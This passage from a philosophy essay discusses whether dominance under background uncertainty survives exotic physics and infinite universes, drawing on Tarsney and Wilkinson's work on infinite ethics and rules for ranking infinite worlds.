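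It is also hard to be certain that these limits hold. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) discusses hypotheses on which our descendants could create new universes or perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. None of these hypotheses is established physics, but giving them zero probability seems overconfident.

A small credence in such physics makes unlimited losses less likely without changing b, so dominance still fails if b is too low, but only at more remote totals. In the last row of the table, suppose a bad AI-run future, which has a one-in-a-million chance, leads to unlimited losses only under physics that the government gives a credence of one in a billion. The chance that the background is bad enough to matter then drops from 0.9% to about one in 15 million. A cautious person therefore has very little reason to refuse, even if the physical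 limits aren't certain.

Under the same physics, distant civilizations could also grow without limit, which would widen the background, but not by enough. Suppose a million other civilizations each face the same chance of unlimited bad growth. Adding one more civilization that faces this chance makes an extremely bad total about a millionth more likely, and this proportion stays the same however bad the total is. The proportional benefit of a fixed gain, however, shrinks towards zero as the total gets worse, so it eventually falls below a millionth. In terms of the tail comparison, a now equals b, so the condition that a be greater than b + 1 fails.

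### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinite good and infinite bad. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so there is no total to be uncertain about and no spread to compare with V. The dominance argument doesn't work here, even though any finite stake may seem tiny beside an infinite background. It relies on changing the chance that total value reaches some level, and saving two more lives doesn't lift an infinite total over any level.

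Tarsney regards this as the most serious objection to his account of background uncertainty and offers only a partial answer. Suppose the total value has a 45% chance of being infinitely bad, a 45% chance of being infinitely good, and is otherwise finite. If one option yields 11 in the finite case and another yields 10, the first dominates because both have the same chances of the infinite cases. He extends this to universes with infinite amounts of both good and bad by treating them all as having a single value that we can't compare with any other. A person can then choose as if the universe were certain to be finite, as long as the choice doesn't affect the chances of the infinite cases.

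This brings back the near-expected-value result, along with its problems. Humanity may be alone if the universe is finite, and the infinite cases can't offset that because they are the same whichever option she chooses. The approach also implies that saving a life in an infinite universe doesn't make that universe better. Tarsney himself finds this way of valuing infinite worlds very unsatisfying.

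Most theories of infinite worlds do better by comparing them place by place. Tarsney and Wilkinson give an example in which one world has values 0, 1, 1 at its first three locations, another has 1, 0, 0, and both have a value of 1 at each of infinitely many others. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives −1, 1, 1 and then zeros, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. A similar rule for uncertain options adds up differences in probability, weighted by value, and ignores every location whose prospects are the same under both options. Almost all the theories they survey include the first rule, and every theory of uncertain options they know of implies the second rule when combined with the first.

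Under these rules, a risk-neutral person whose choice predictably affects only a finite region can ignore the background and maximize expected value in that region. But the rules extend a risk-neutral theory, so they give a cautious person no reason to become risk-neutral.

Her uncertainty about the background doesn't give her one if there are infinitely many distant civilizations, each equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. Any two possible universes then almost certainly differ in infinitely many places, some for the better and some for the worse, and the sum of the differences doesn't converge, so the theories don't rank them. In the Basic Gamble, winning in a slightly worse universe could make up for losing in a slightly better one. That can't happen here, because neither universe is better than the other.

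We may be able to restore the argument by fixing everything outside some huge but finite region, so that the person is uncertain only about what is inside it. The theories can rank universes that differ only within the region, so her uncertainty about it works as a finite background. If a gamble dominates whatever lies outside the region, it is hard to see how she could justify refusing it.

The region can be as large as we like, but fixing everything outside it also fixes whatever distant civilizations have in common, such as their average value, which could be worked out from infinitely many of them. The gamble therefore has to be favourable under every possible average. The background then comes only from variation that civilizations don't share, and its tails may be too thin for strict dominance. But as the region grows, the background widens, and the totals at which the gamble does worse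 become less probable. If the person accepts this reasoning, any choice with a finite stake can come as close as we like to being a small gamble. An infinite universe also rules out the possibility that humanity is alone, provided life has some fixed chance of arising in each part of it.

None of this works if the choice has infinite effects. If our descendants might create new universes, raising humanity's chance of survival also raises the chance that infinitely many people will exist. Tarsney and Wilkinson show that if all those people would have good lives, raising the probability of their existence from 50% to 51% is better than any finite benefit. If infinitely many of them would have good lives and infinitely many would have bad ones, the rules don't determine which option is better.

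More powerful theories might rank some of these cases, but probably not all. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof about rankings on which a world is better if everyone in it is better off, and swapping welfare levels among finitely many people makes no difference. Any ranking that meets these two modest requirements must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or be impossible to describe explicitly. They think the problem is most likely to arise in choices that affect humanity's long-term survival or values, since everyday choices are unlikely to have predictable effects on infinitely many people.
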